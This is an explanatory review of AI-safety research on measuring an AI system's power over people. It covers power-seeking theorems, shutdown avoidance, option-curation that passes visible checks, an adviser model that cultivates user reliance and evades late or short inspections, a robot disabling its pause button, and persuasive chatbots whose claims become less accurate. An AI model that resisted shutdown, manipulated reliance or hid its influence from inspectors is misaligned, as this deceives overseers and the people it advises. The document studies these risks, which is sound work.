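Revoking trust is also slower and less certain than revoking access. An administrator can delete a password in a minute but has no such quick way to make 300 officials stop trusting an adviser. The ministry could stop the advice by switching the adviser off, but the officials would keep the beliefs they had already formed. Trust may also pass to a new system without anyone planning it. If the developer replaces the model but keeps the name, officials may go on trusting it although they have no experience of the new model.

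An auditor can add up the money in several accounts and know roughly what the total could buy, but cannot add up trust in the same way. If officials comply with 90 per cent of an adviser's requests about motorways but none about trams, the high compliance on motorways does not make up for the refusals on trams. The auditor would therefore have to test each kind of request separately, and probably each group of officials. Dependence is different from trust, because a ministry may still need an adviser it no longer trusts.

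### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues also used their framework to study whether most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. The basic argument relies on counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of two other states. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the agent does better by staying on in the other four.

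The theorems extend this count to much larger environments. They apply when the futures open to the agent after one choice contain a copy of the futures after another, meaning that the smaller set fits inside the larger if we relabel some states. The choice with more options then tends to give the agent more POWER and, under further conditions, tends to be the best one. Here "tends" means that, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many of their rearrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

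One application is Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations, so most reward functions favour staying alive. Shutdown often limits an AI's options in the same way, so in many such environments the best policies for most goals avoid it.

The results cover perfect planners in finite worlds, but real systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

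Human responses make the theorems harder to apply. In the ministry example, "a motorway with probability 0.9, otherwise the existing road" is not a relabelled copy of "the existing road for certain", so the theorems do not apply. We can still calculate directly that the existing road is the best of the three outcomes for a third of random goals, so the other two-thirds give the adviser a reason to recommend a change. If officials trust the adviser more and follow 90 per cent of its advice instead of 20, it can gain more by recommending a change, but the share of goals that favour doing so stays the same.

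A goal can also favour the route with less POWER. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first route is best for only a third of random goals. Similarly, an adviser might gain more POWER by spending months earning trust across the whole ministry, even though most of its possible goals would need only one official's signature.

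*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems beyond perfect planners to a wide range of "retargetable" decision-makers, procedures that someone can direct towards different goals by changing their settings. Many training processes fit this description. Turner also shows that a larger share of settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

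The same work, Turner's doctoral dissertation, puts the idea of attainable reward to practical use. In *attainable utility preservation*, an agent receives reward for its assigned task but loses some for changing its ability to carry out other tasks. Agents trained this way behaved cautiously in simple simulated worlds even when Turner generated the other tasks at random, so nobody had to list the side effects that mattered. An AI adviser trained this way would lose reward for winning an official's trust only if the simulation included officials who could come to trust it.

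### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad accepts the theorems as mathematics but objects that they do not support the conclusions people draw from them. POWER is compatible with any goal, including good ones. An agent might seek the best position from which to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Avoiding shutdown would make a harmful agent harder to stop, but the theorems do not show that an agent would have harmful aims.

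Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the two numbers, he would be a robber. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements would favour a crime. It doesn't follow that he came close to being a criminal, because whatever formed his character did not assign values at random. Training doesn't either, and he thinks an intelligent system trained on reasonably good data could learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off.

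Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had earlier described a "wise fool" problem. In arguments of this kind, AI agents are assumed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but their minds are modelled with simple tools that leave little room for moral reasoning. The objection seems to apply especially well to soft power, since a system that can persuade a ministry to do almost anything must understand what officials care about.

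Turner had already answered a similar objection in his dissertation by arguing that a system may know exactly what people want and still not do it. Thorstad grants that a system could understand morality without being moved by it, but replies that this has to be argued for, not assumed. Turner and colleagues had also acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they added that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. So the theorems give us a reason to check a system for power-seeking, but no estimate of how likely we are to find it.

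Those criticisms concern what an agent will do, so they don't undermine POWER as a description of what it could do. Another of Thorstad's examples is more troubling for the measure itself. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. If agents behaved that way, we could easily keep them from causing harm by teaching them about Dreamland. If they did not, because they recognised that one sheep-counting state is much like another, the number of states would be a poor guide to what agents want.

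The same problem affects the ministry example. Suppose an analyst divides "motorway" into ten outcomes that differ only in the colour of the road signs, and gives each an independent reward. The adviser can now choose among 12 outcomes, and its POWER at 90 per cent compliance rises from 0.725 to about 0.88, although it has no more influence over the ministry than before. The analyst can avoid this by counting only differences that matter, but must then judge which ones do. Calculating POWER requires a list of outcomes and an assumption about how likely different goals are, though not knowledge of the adviser's actual goals.

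### Ranking power without an average

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines an agent's power by the *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that it can bring about from its current position. One position gives the agent at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does, and strictly more if it also offers at least one that the other doesn't. This definition compares positions without averaging over goals.

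By this definition, an adviser that officials follow 90 per cent of the time has more power than one they follow 20 per cent of the time. The more trusted adviser can match the other's influence by recommending the motorway only two times in nine and the existing road otherwise, which gives the motorway a probability of 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2. It can also do things that the less trusted adviser cannot. This comparison requires no assumptions about what either adviser wants.

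Tarsney proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the position with strictly more power. The proof assumes that the agent is not indifferent to everything, and it neither favours any outcome in advance nor excludes any possible goal. It also assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The choice is still not certain, since an adviser that wants the existing road, for example, gains nothing from extra trust.

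Any agent that has preferences gains from a new position that extends its possibilities in every direction. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute may come close to providing this, though he says the comparison involves a good deal of idealisation. Trust that covers only some requests is further from providing it.

His definition often gives no ranking. For example, officials might follow one adviser 90 per cent of the time on motorways and never on trams, and another 20 per cent of the time on both. POWER ranks the first adviser higher, at 0.65 against 0.55. His definition ranks neither higher, because the first can never produce a tram line and the second can never make a motorway 90 per cent likely, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. A system aiming for a tram line would do better as the second adviser.

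Tarsney shows that no definition could remove such gaps without assuming more about the agent's goals. His proof uses three outcomes and compares the power to *block* with the power to *promote*. An adviser with the power to block can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. One with the power to promote can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

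Suppose that two outcomes are worth 1 to the adviser and one is worth 0. Blocking the bad outcome gives the adviser 1, while promoting a good one gives it only 4/5. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, promoting the good outcome gives 3/5 and blocking a bad one gives only 1/2. An easily satisfied agent therefore prefers to block, while a demanding one prefers to promote. We cannot tell which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. POWER would still rank the two positions, scoring blocking at 0.625 and promoting at 0.6 if rewards are uniform, but this order comes from the assumption about rewards.

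The gaps matter less at the top of the scale. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty *absolute power*, which no other position can exceed. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order at the same time as the others. This power requires no money or authority, and it lasts only as long as the others keep deferring. An AI adviser in a sufficiently deferential ministry would be in the same position.

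This example also shows that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. Tarsney thinks it must, at least partly, when people want different things and won't defer, but he leaves open when an agent that seeks power will also seek to disempower others. He describes his paper as a partial defence of the claim that power is useful for most goals, which Thorstad and others had questioned. He thinks even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be more than enough reason to worry. But he doesn't argue that the goals of real systems resemble random ones, so Thorstad's objection about how agents acquire their values still stands.

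### Choosing which options people see

In these examples the officials knew that the motorway, the tram line and the existing road were available. An adviser that prepares the list of options could have power without persuading anyone. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) treats this as a form of power in its own right. Political scientists would recognise it as agenda control, but the paper, written by researchers at the AI lab of the bank Grupo Santander, describes it in terms that engineers could build into a system.

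They define *selection power* as an agent's capacity to influence outcomes by shaping the options, controlling which of them people see, and framing the ones that remain. A *selection function* takes the AI's internal state and the situation, and returns a subset of the options the rules allow to show to the decision-maker. The AI has selection power if it controls this function by itself, even if a human makes every final decision.

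We can calculate how much power this gives in a simple case. Suppose there are four permitted projects, and the adviser must show an official two of them. The official always picks the one she likes better, and the adviser knows her preferences. It can obtain any project except her least favourite by pairing it with one she likes less. With uniform rewards, its POWER is 3/4, compared with 4/5 if it made the decision itself and 1/2 if it had no influence. If it has to show her three projects, it can obtain only her top two, and its POWER falls to 2/3. If it has to show all four, it has no influence. The official's opinions never change, so a test of whether the adviser had persuaded her would not detect its influence.

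Checking each recommendation would not reveal the problem either. Every project on the list may be legal, affordable and well explained, even though the list omits the one the minister would have chosen. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call this "cosmetic alignment", meaning that the system passes every check on its visible behaviour while the outcomes drift from what the people in charge intended. Filters that block forbidden actions cannot help, because nothing on the list is forbidden.

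They propose leaving the AI free to reason while restricting its control over which options people see and what it can do. A separate process generates the options, and other controls outside the AI govern how the list is shortened and check the reasons given for each option. They tested the design in several regulated financial scenarios, including attempts to game thresholds and to exploit the order and framing of options. They report that it prevented the AI from fixing the outcome with certainty, although choices still tended to cluster on some options. The design does not cover deliberate manipulation of the person who makes the final decision, so an AI that could not remove an option from the list might still talk that person out of choosing it.

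## A model in which advice builds reliance

The examples of POWER treated officials' trust in the adviser as fixed. In practice, people who find advice useful tend to check it less, so earlier messages affect how much influence later ones have. Oberman, a researcher at McGill University, builds this into a mathematical model of an AI system that can only send messages. He argues that people's freedom to ignore any one message, the usual reason for thinking such a system safe, does not show that it is safe over a whole relationship.

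### How reliance grows

In each round of the model, the adviser sends a message and the person acts. With probability ε (epsilon), the person follows the message. Otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. The adviser has no influence if ε is 0, and in effect chooses the person's actions if ε is 1.

This number differs from both the compliance rate and Dahl's M. In the earlier example, the transport ministry approved 30 per cent of projects unprompted and 75 per cent of those its adviser recommended. Suppose the ministry follows a share ε of recommendations whatever they are, and judges the other recommended projects as it would unprompted. Then ε + 0.3(1 − ε) = 0.75, so ε is about 0.64. The compliance rate is higher, at 0.75, because it includes recommended projects that officials judged for themselves and approved. M is lower, at 0.45, because it excludes projects that officials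 approved because the adviser recommended them but would have approved anyway.

Reliance then changes from one round to the next:

ε(next round) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

The first term describes disuse. If the adviser does nothing to maintain reliance, a share δ (delta) of it fades each round. The second term describes cultivation. Each message has a strength η (eta), which is high if the message flatters the person, keeps them engaged or encourages them to depend on the adviser. Oberman multiplies η by 1 − ε because a person who already follows most of the advice has little independence left to lose.

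If η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade, a person who starts with no reliance follows about 10 per cent of the advice after ten rounds and 18 per cent after twenty. If the adviser cultivates in every round, reliance settles at η/(η + δ). It therefore levels off at one half if the fading rate δ equals the building rate η, and approaches 1 if reliance never fades.

Some evidence suggests that an AI system's messages can affect how much people rely on it. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied people who ask chatbots subjective personal questions. It analysed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 participants and found that models biased towards a particular perspective led to more use of this kind. However, people who ask for advice more often do not necessarily follow more of it.

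### What the person can guarantee and what the adviser can change

Oberman measures the person's power by what the person can still secure, and the adviser's power by how far it can move events from the course they would have taken without it.

For every possible way of valuing outcomes, we find the person's plan that does best if the adviser sends the most damaging messages it can. The value of that plan under those messages is what the person can *guarantee*. The person's power is the collection of all these guarantees.

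In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task, which is worth 1 to them, and an easy one, which is worth 0. Left alone, they would always choose the hard task. The adviser can divert them to the easy task in a share ε of rounds, so they can guarantee an average of only 1 − ε per round, or 0.53 when ε = 0.47.

We calculate the adviser's power by comparing what happens under its influence with what would happen if the person carried on as usual. The gap between the two is the largest difference in the probability of any event, called the *total variation distance*. The adviser's power is the largest gap that any series of messages could produce. In a single round, this equals ε if the adviser can direct an action the person would not have taken.

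The two measures can give different results. Suppose an official must choose between two routes for a road and values them equally. An adviser that she follows 47 per cent of the time has a power of 0.47 over the choice, but by her own values she has nothing to lose. Total variation also does not depend on how different the outcomes are, so the adviser would score the same 0.47 if the alternative to her usual choice were a disaster.

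If the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done, giving it more influence never increases what the person can guarantee. This is because a more trusted adviser can imitate a less trusted one by sometimes telling the person to do what they would have done anyway. Without this condition, influence can hurt the adviser, as when it can only recommend motorways but its reward depends on tram lines.

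The adviser's effects can grow large even when ε is low. Oberman describes a world with a good state and a bad state, in which nobody can leave the bad one. Suppose an adviser urges the ministry every month to sell the land reserved for a railway, and each time there is a 5 per cent chance that officials follow the advice. The adviser would look almost powerless in any one month, but if the sale is irreversible, the chance that officials have sold the land after 14 months is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51 per cent.

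The person's guarantee also falls if the adviser is kind. Oberman considers an adviser that always recommends what the person was going to do anyway. The person does the hard task every round and gets the full value of 1, but can guarantee only 1 − ε because they could not fully resist if the adviser changed its behaviour. He also defines a disempowerment index, which compares what the person could originally attain alone with what they can attain given the adviser's actual messages. For the kind adviser the index is zero, even though the guarantee has fallen by ε, because the index does not account for what could happen if the adviser changed.

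### Why Oberman does not average over goals

Neither measure averages over the adviser's possible goals. Oberman agrees with Thorstad and other critics that the theorems about power-seeking depend heavily on the assumption behind such an average. He also objects that POWER mixes control with luck, so an adviser with no influence could still score 0.5.

He considers two alternatives that avoid the average. Comparing positions by set inclusion leaves many pairs unranked. Empowerment, the information-based measure, gives a number but does not indicate whether the person can still get what they value.

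Without a distribution over goals, Oberman cannot claim that most goals would lead an adviser to seek influence. He instead predicts the adviser's behaviour from one particular reward, the approval of its users. His forecast that the adviser's power will grow therefore depends on that reward, even though his measure of that power applies whatever the adviser's goal.

### Answering or cultivating

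In each round, the adviser can either *answer*, by giving the most helpful reply it can, or *cultivate*, by sending a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. Its reward is the approval it receives. Cultivating lowers that approval by c in the current round. But Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser question the same answer less and rate it more highly, so reliance, once built, adds α × ε to the adviser's approval in every round.

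In Oberman's example α is 1, c is 0.1 and η is 0.01, and reliance does not fade. If nobody relies on the adviser yet, its first cultivating message costs 0.1 and raises ε by 0.01. That brings in an extra 0.01 of approval in each later round. The adviser values later rounds less, by the discount factor γ, so all those future gains are worth

0.01 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ)

This equals the cost of 0.1 when γ/(1 − γ) is 10, so the threshold for γ is 10/11, or about 0.909. An adviser that maximises approval always answers when γ is below the threshold and begins by cultivating when γ is above it. When reliance does not fade, the general threshold is c/(αη + c).

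Each message adds less than the one before, because less independence remains. At γ = 0.95 the first message is worth 0.19, and a message sent when reliance has reached ε is worth 0.19 × (1 − ε). That value falls to the cost of 0.1 when ε is about 0.474, so the adviser stops cultivating reliance at that point. It does all its cultivating at the start, because reliance gained early benefits it in more rounds. After that, it only answers.

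| Discount factor γ | Future value of the first cultivating message (cost 0.1) | Rounds of cultivation | Reliance ε at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 229 | 0.90 |

Oberman interprets the discount factor as describing how people deploy the adviser rather than the adviser's character. A system that remembers its users and deals with them for years has more future approval to gain than one that starts afresh with each conversation. An AI system with the same reward for approval could therefore be harmless in one product and steadily build reliance in another.

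The result is also sensitive to the other numbers. If α were 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and the adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 would never cultivate. Fading matters even more. If reliance fades by a share δ each round, the gain of 0.01 from the first message fades too, and its total value stays below 0.01/δ however patient the adviser is. At a δ of 0.1 or more, this can't exceed what the adviser gives up by cultivating, so it never cultivates. Whether an approval-seeking adviser would build reliance in a real ministry therefore depends partly on how quickly officials recover their independence between consultations.

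### Why one reading is not enough

An inspector who measured reliance on the day the ministry installed the adviser would find ε = 0 in every row of the table. That reading would be correct, but it would not show whether reliance would later be 0, 0.47 or 0.90. Oberman proves more generally that, for any initial reading below 1 and any share of the person's guarantee less than the whole, the eventual loss in his example exceeds that share if the adviser is sufficiently patient. An inspector who knows the initial reading but not how long the relationship will last therefore cannot put a useful upper limit on the loss.

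Short trials can mislead for the same reason. Suppose that γ is 0.95 and that reliance returns to zero at the end of each session. In a session of 15 rounds, the first cultivating message can produce gains in only the 14 later rounds. Those gains are worth about 0.097, just under the cost, so the adviser does best by always answering. With a sixteenth round they are worth about 0.102, and the adviser does better by cultivating reliance. A ministry that tested an adviser in 15-round sessions before adopting it permanently would have tested it under conditions that gave it no reason to build reliance.

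Checking messages one at a time would not solve the problem, because in the model what a message recommends is separate from how much reliance it builds. For example, the adviser could recommend the bus lane that an official already planned to approve, and praise her judgement. Researchers who compared her decision with and without the message would find no difference, even though the message had made her more likely to follow the next one. A rule that no message may shift behaviour by more than the current value of ε would not help either. No message could break the rule, because ε is already the most that a message can shift behaviour.

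An inspector who starts watching too late can also miss the cultivation. At γ = 0.95 the adviser stops cultivating after 64 rounds. An inspector who read every message from round 65 on would see only the most helpful answers the adviser could give. The person would still be following 47 per cent of its advice, because reliance doesn't fade in this example.

An inspector would do better to measure ε repeatedly. If it rose from 0 to 0.18 over twenty rounds, the inspector could infer that each message was closing about 1 per cent of the remaining gap. But each measurement would require some recommendations that differed from what the person would otherwise have done, because when the person and the AI agree, the inspector cannot tell who is following whom. Asking people how much they rely on AI would probably be less accurate. In *LLMs as Oracles*, participants who donated their chat records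 underestimated how often they took personal questions to chatbots, and many were surprised by the figures.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature, which he chose because it is simple enough to support proofs. The equation represents all compliance with one number. It would take at least two to describe an official who follows 90 per cent of the advice on motorways and none on trams, and how often she follows advice might also depend on whether she is tired, busy or new to the job.

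The person in the model either obeys a message or ignores it, without drawing inferences from it. But a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Many people would hope to use advice this way, and doing so could let them secure more than the model implies. Oberman shows that someone who draws such inferences can guarantee at least as much as someone who only obeys or ignores messages. He leaves open whether the guarantee for someone who draws inferences falls steadily as ε rises between 0 and 1.

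Reliance in the model also never depends on whether the advice is good. An adviser could give terrible advice for a year without losing any trust, as long as its messages were engaging enough. Oberman chose this deliberately because he wants limits that hold in the worst case, but it makes the model a poor description of an ordinary relationship. It also fits poorly with his own illustration, in which a driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right. In the model, the adviser chooses between answering and cultivating, and a helpful answer builds no reliance. If helpful answers built it too, as they seem to for the driver, ε could rise without the adviser giving up any approval to raise it.

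The model also leaves out two changes in the person. The first is a change in what they want, the kind of influence that Lukes emphasised, which Oberman leaves to future work. His measures would therefore miss the change in the officials who gradually came to care about driving time and forgot about bus passengers. The second is the loss of skill, because he always compares the person with what they could do alone at the start. If the ministry's engineers forget how to forecast traffic, they become worse off on their own even if ε stays the same, and resetting their reliance to zero would not bring the skill back.

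Finally, Oberman chose values of α, c and η that make the switch easy to see, and estimated none of his numbers from data. The model shows the conditions under which a system rewarded for approval could have an incentive to build reliance, but it does not estimate how often those conditions hold.

### Measuring what people can achieve

Oberman's guarantee assumes that the adviser will send the worst messages it can. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead propose a measure that starts from what people can achieve given how the AI system will actually behave. They want AI systems to pursue it as their objective, but one can also use it to assess how much power people have left.

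Their metric is roughly the number of different goals a person could reach, counted in bits. A *goal* is a set of states of the world that the person might want to bring about. For each goal, we estimate the probability V that the person would reach it if they tried. The person's power is then

W = log₂(sum of V² over all possible goals)

If an official can have whichever of four projects she likes, every V is 1 and her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If mistakes reduce each V to 0.9, her power falls to about 1.7 bits. If each V is 0.5, it is zero. Squaring the probabilities gives extra weight to reliability, so two certain options give her more power than four that each work half the time.

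Unlike POWER and empowerment, the metric includes a model of how people make decisions. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, explains why this matters. Someone who receives a remote control for the universe, but no explanation of the buttons, has not gained much power. Suppose there are 16 buttons and each reliably produces a different outcome. Empowerment is 4 bits whether or not the person knows which button is which, because it depends only on what the actions could bring about. With Heitzig and Potham's formula, a person who knows the buttons has 4 bits. One who must guess has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching each goal, which gives −4 bits. (A negative score means that chance settles most of what happens.)

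Heitzig and Potham model people as acting partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation. People in the model have beliefs about how others will behave, which reflect social norms. They are cautious about the AI system, and plan as if it will take the worst action that it has not committed itself to avoiding. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this last assumption to give the system a reason to make clear promises, such as labelling its buttons, rather than for realism.

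These assumptions affect the score. Suppose a person is 7.4 times as likely to pick the option that serves their goal as any particular other option. With six options they have about 1.1 bits of power, but with sixteen they have only about 0.8, because they pick the wrong one more often. A perfectly rational person would always gain power from having more options. An analyst who overestimated people's judgement could therefore conclude that an AI system was giving them power when it was in fact overwhelming them with choices.

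### The 2026 version

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the basic formula but derive much of it from axioms, or conditions they think any reasonable measure should meet. One is that adding a goal the person cannot reach should not change the measured power. Together with some standard conditions, this means the measure must sum a separate contribution from each goal. Another is that shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power. A third is that delaying every goal by the same amount should not change which of two situations gives more power. These last two conditions together require raising each probability to an exponent greater than 1. Finally, a person's power in two unconnected areas of life should add up, which requires the logarithm.

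The axioms leave some choices open. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest formula for a person's chance of reaching a goal, with a discount for delay, and they give separate arguments for squaring it. Somebody else must now supply the model of human behaviour as an input, and it has to predict what a person with any given goal would do in any given situation.

They also combine the scores of many people in a way that protects those with the least power. At the setting they recommended in 2025, if one person loses their last bit, no gain to one other person who already has a bit can make up for it. Two officials with 1 bit each have a combined score of 0. If one drops to 0 bits and the other rises to 10, the combined score falls slightly, even though their average rises from 1 bit to 5. With a simple average, a ministry could report that its staff had gained power while some of them could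 no longer decide anything.

### What the analyst must know

The metric requires a list of the things people might want, though not knowledge of what a particular person wants, and it gives every goal on the list equal weight. POWER had a similar problem with the colour of road signs. If the analyst divides "motorway" into ten goals with different signs, the official who could have any of four projects can now reach 13 goals, and her score rises from 2 bits to about 3.7. Heitzig and Potham recognise this kind of distortion and suggest, as an alternative, treating every state in the model of the world as a possible goal, but then the score depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

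Even so, a list of human goals is easier to defend than a distribution over an AI system's goals, because researchers can ask people what they might want and study what they have pursued. They have no comparable way to check a list of goals for a system whose aims are unknown.

An outside inspector would have more trouble with the probabilities, because each V depends on what the AI system will do. If a system is built to pursue the metric, its designers can calculate its behaviour along with the score. For any other system, the inspector must forecast its behaviour, though not its motives. The score would be wrong if the system behaved well under inspection and differently afterwards. Oberman avoids this problem by assuming the system sends the worst messages, but this counts reliance on a helpful adviser as a loss.

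The two approaches therefore treat dependence differently. Suppose the official can have any of four projects built with the adviser's help, but only one without it. She scores the full 2 bits on Heitzig and Potham's metric, as does a colleague who could have any of the four built without help. To make dependence count, Heitzig and Potham suggest including a chance that the system will stop working or become corrupt. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it fails before she acts, her score falls to about 1.8 bits, while her colleague's stays at 2. The size of the penalty depends on the chance of failure, which the analyst has to choose.

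Dependence can give a system that pursues the metric a reason to resist interruption. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause button. A working button gives people an extra choice, but pausing the robot takes away the power its help gives them. In one of their simulations, the robot adds 10 bits to a person's power and leaves the button working only if it expects the person to pause it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. This limit falls as people gain more from the robot's help.

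A high score also does not show that people understand their situation. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate and reach more of their goals. It might also gain more power than it gives them, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. In both cases, the metric would count the benefit to people but not the deception or the robot's own gain.

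Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the square the person wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The designers had supplied the list of goals and the simulated person's way of choosing, but an inspector of a real system would have to estimate both. Heitzig and Potham leave developing and testing methods for estimating the metric in larger settings to a further paper.

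## Experiments on how far AI can change minds

Oberman's model includes a number for how often a person follows an AI system's messages, but he did not estimate it from data. Persuasion researchers come closer to measuring it by having people talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a position, then recording how far their opinions move. These experiments measure only a conversation's effect on the participant, so they provide little evidence about dependence or delegated authority.

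### The standard design

A participant reads a statement, such as "the government should build the new motorway", and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. They then talk to the chatbot and rate the statement again. The researchers choose at random who talks to the persuasive chatbot and who joins a control group, whose members have an unrelated chat or no conversation at all. The *persuasive effect* is a subtraction:

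persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose that 200 officials in the transport ministry give the motorway an average rating of 40. Half discuss it with the AI adviser and finish with an average of 55, while the other half chat about gardening and finish with 43. The persuasive effect is 12 points. Without the control group, we would have credited the adviser with 15 points, including 3 that came from something else, perhaps from thinking about the question twice. The first rating also lets researchers correct for chance differences between the groups and see whose opinion moved.

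An average effect of 12 points could mean that every official moved by 12 points, or that a quarter of them moved by 48 and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 12 per cent of officials changed sides.

This is Dahl's M with ratings in place of probabilities. It avoids the problem of the chameleon because the researchers fix the position in advance, so a chatbot cannot score well by guessing what people already think and recommending it.

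### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used this design with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. It tested 19 *large language models*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people further than reading did. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model had an effect 3.6 points larger.

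Larger models, and models that knew more about their audience, were only slightly more persuasive, though many people had expected both factors to make a large difference. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Telling the model about the participant's views and background added about 0.4 points.

*Post-training*, in which developers adjust how a trained model behaves, could make more difference than model size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would move a person most, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the freely available models' average of 7.3, but only about 0.6 points to the commercial models' average. It made one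 small model at least as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o, so an inspector who looked only for large models would miss some persuasive ones.

The model's instructions also mattered. Telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6. Some more psychological approaches, such as reframing the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

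The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more of them were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. An automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, and its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the later version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of the claims it made were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

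The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims runs short of true ones and includes false ones.

Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training raised the estimated effect from 9.4 points to 15.9. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect of the combination was 26.1 points. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share that were inaccurate rose from 16 to 30 per cent. If the relationship between the number of claims and persuasion is causal, then at 0.3 points per claim, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points gained.

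### Debaters and fundraisers

A persuasive effect of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a capable human could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI systems in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champions in competitive debating. The debaters chose the ten policy issues that everyone argued about, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In three of the experiments, the researchers measured opinions:

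| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
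| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In the experiments with online workers and debaters, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and even the best persuader's effect was 4 points below the AI average.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

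That lead disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human speed and length. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which fits the earlier finding that much of the persuasive effect comes from claims. Shorter, slower replies change a conversation in other ways too, and participants felt less understood. But their ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far as their ratings of feeling understood.

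The tie helps to explain the AI's advantage but does not limit it in practice, because no ministry would make its adviser type slowly. The officials would get the full 37 claims, and the experiments suggest that they would be poor at spotting the false ones. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity over seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with one of 18 canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. AI persuasion can therefore change what people do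 as well as what they say they think, though participants here were deciding only what to do with £1 they had just been given. The canvassers were typing, and they might do better face to face.

### How long the effect lasts

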